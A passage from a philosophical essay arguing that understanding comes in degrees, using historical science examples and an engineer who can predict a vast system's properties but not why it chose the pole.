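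The possibility of being judged this way doesn't show that we understand nothing now. Anaxagoras knew nothing about gravity, but we don't think he therefore failed to understand eclipses. Understanding comes in degrees, as it does on Dellsén's account, so a later astronomer can better understand something that an earlier one understood a little.

The people in these examples understood something when they could use a theory to work out correctly things that nobody had told them, such as what hydrogen would do to a calx or how an eclipse would look from the Moon. An engineer can do this with the general description when she works out how hot the vast system can run or how old its information from the far side will be. If the argument from earlier ages is meant to show only this, it succeeds. But the description doesn't help her understand why the system chose the pole, because none of her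 formulas would have led her to expect the pole rather than the equator.
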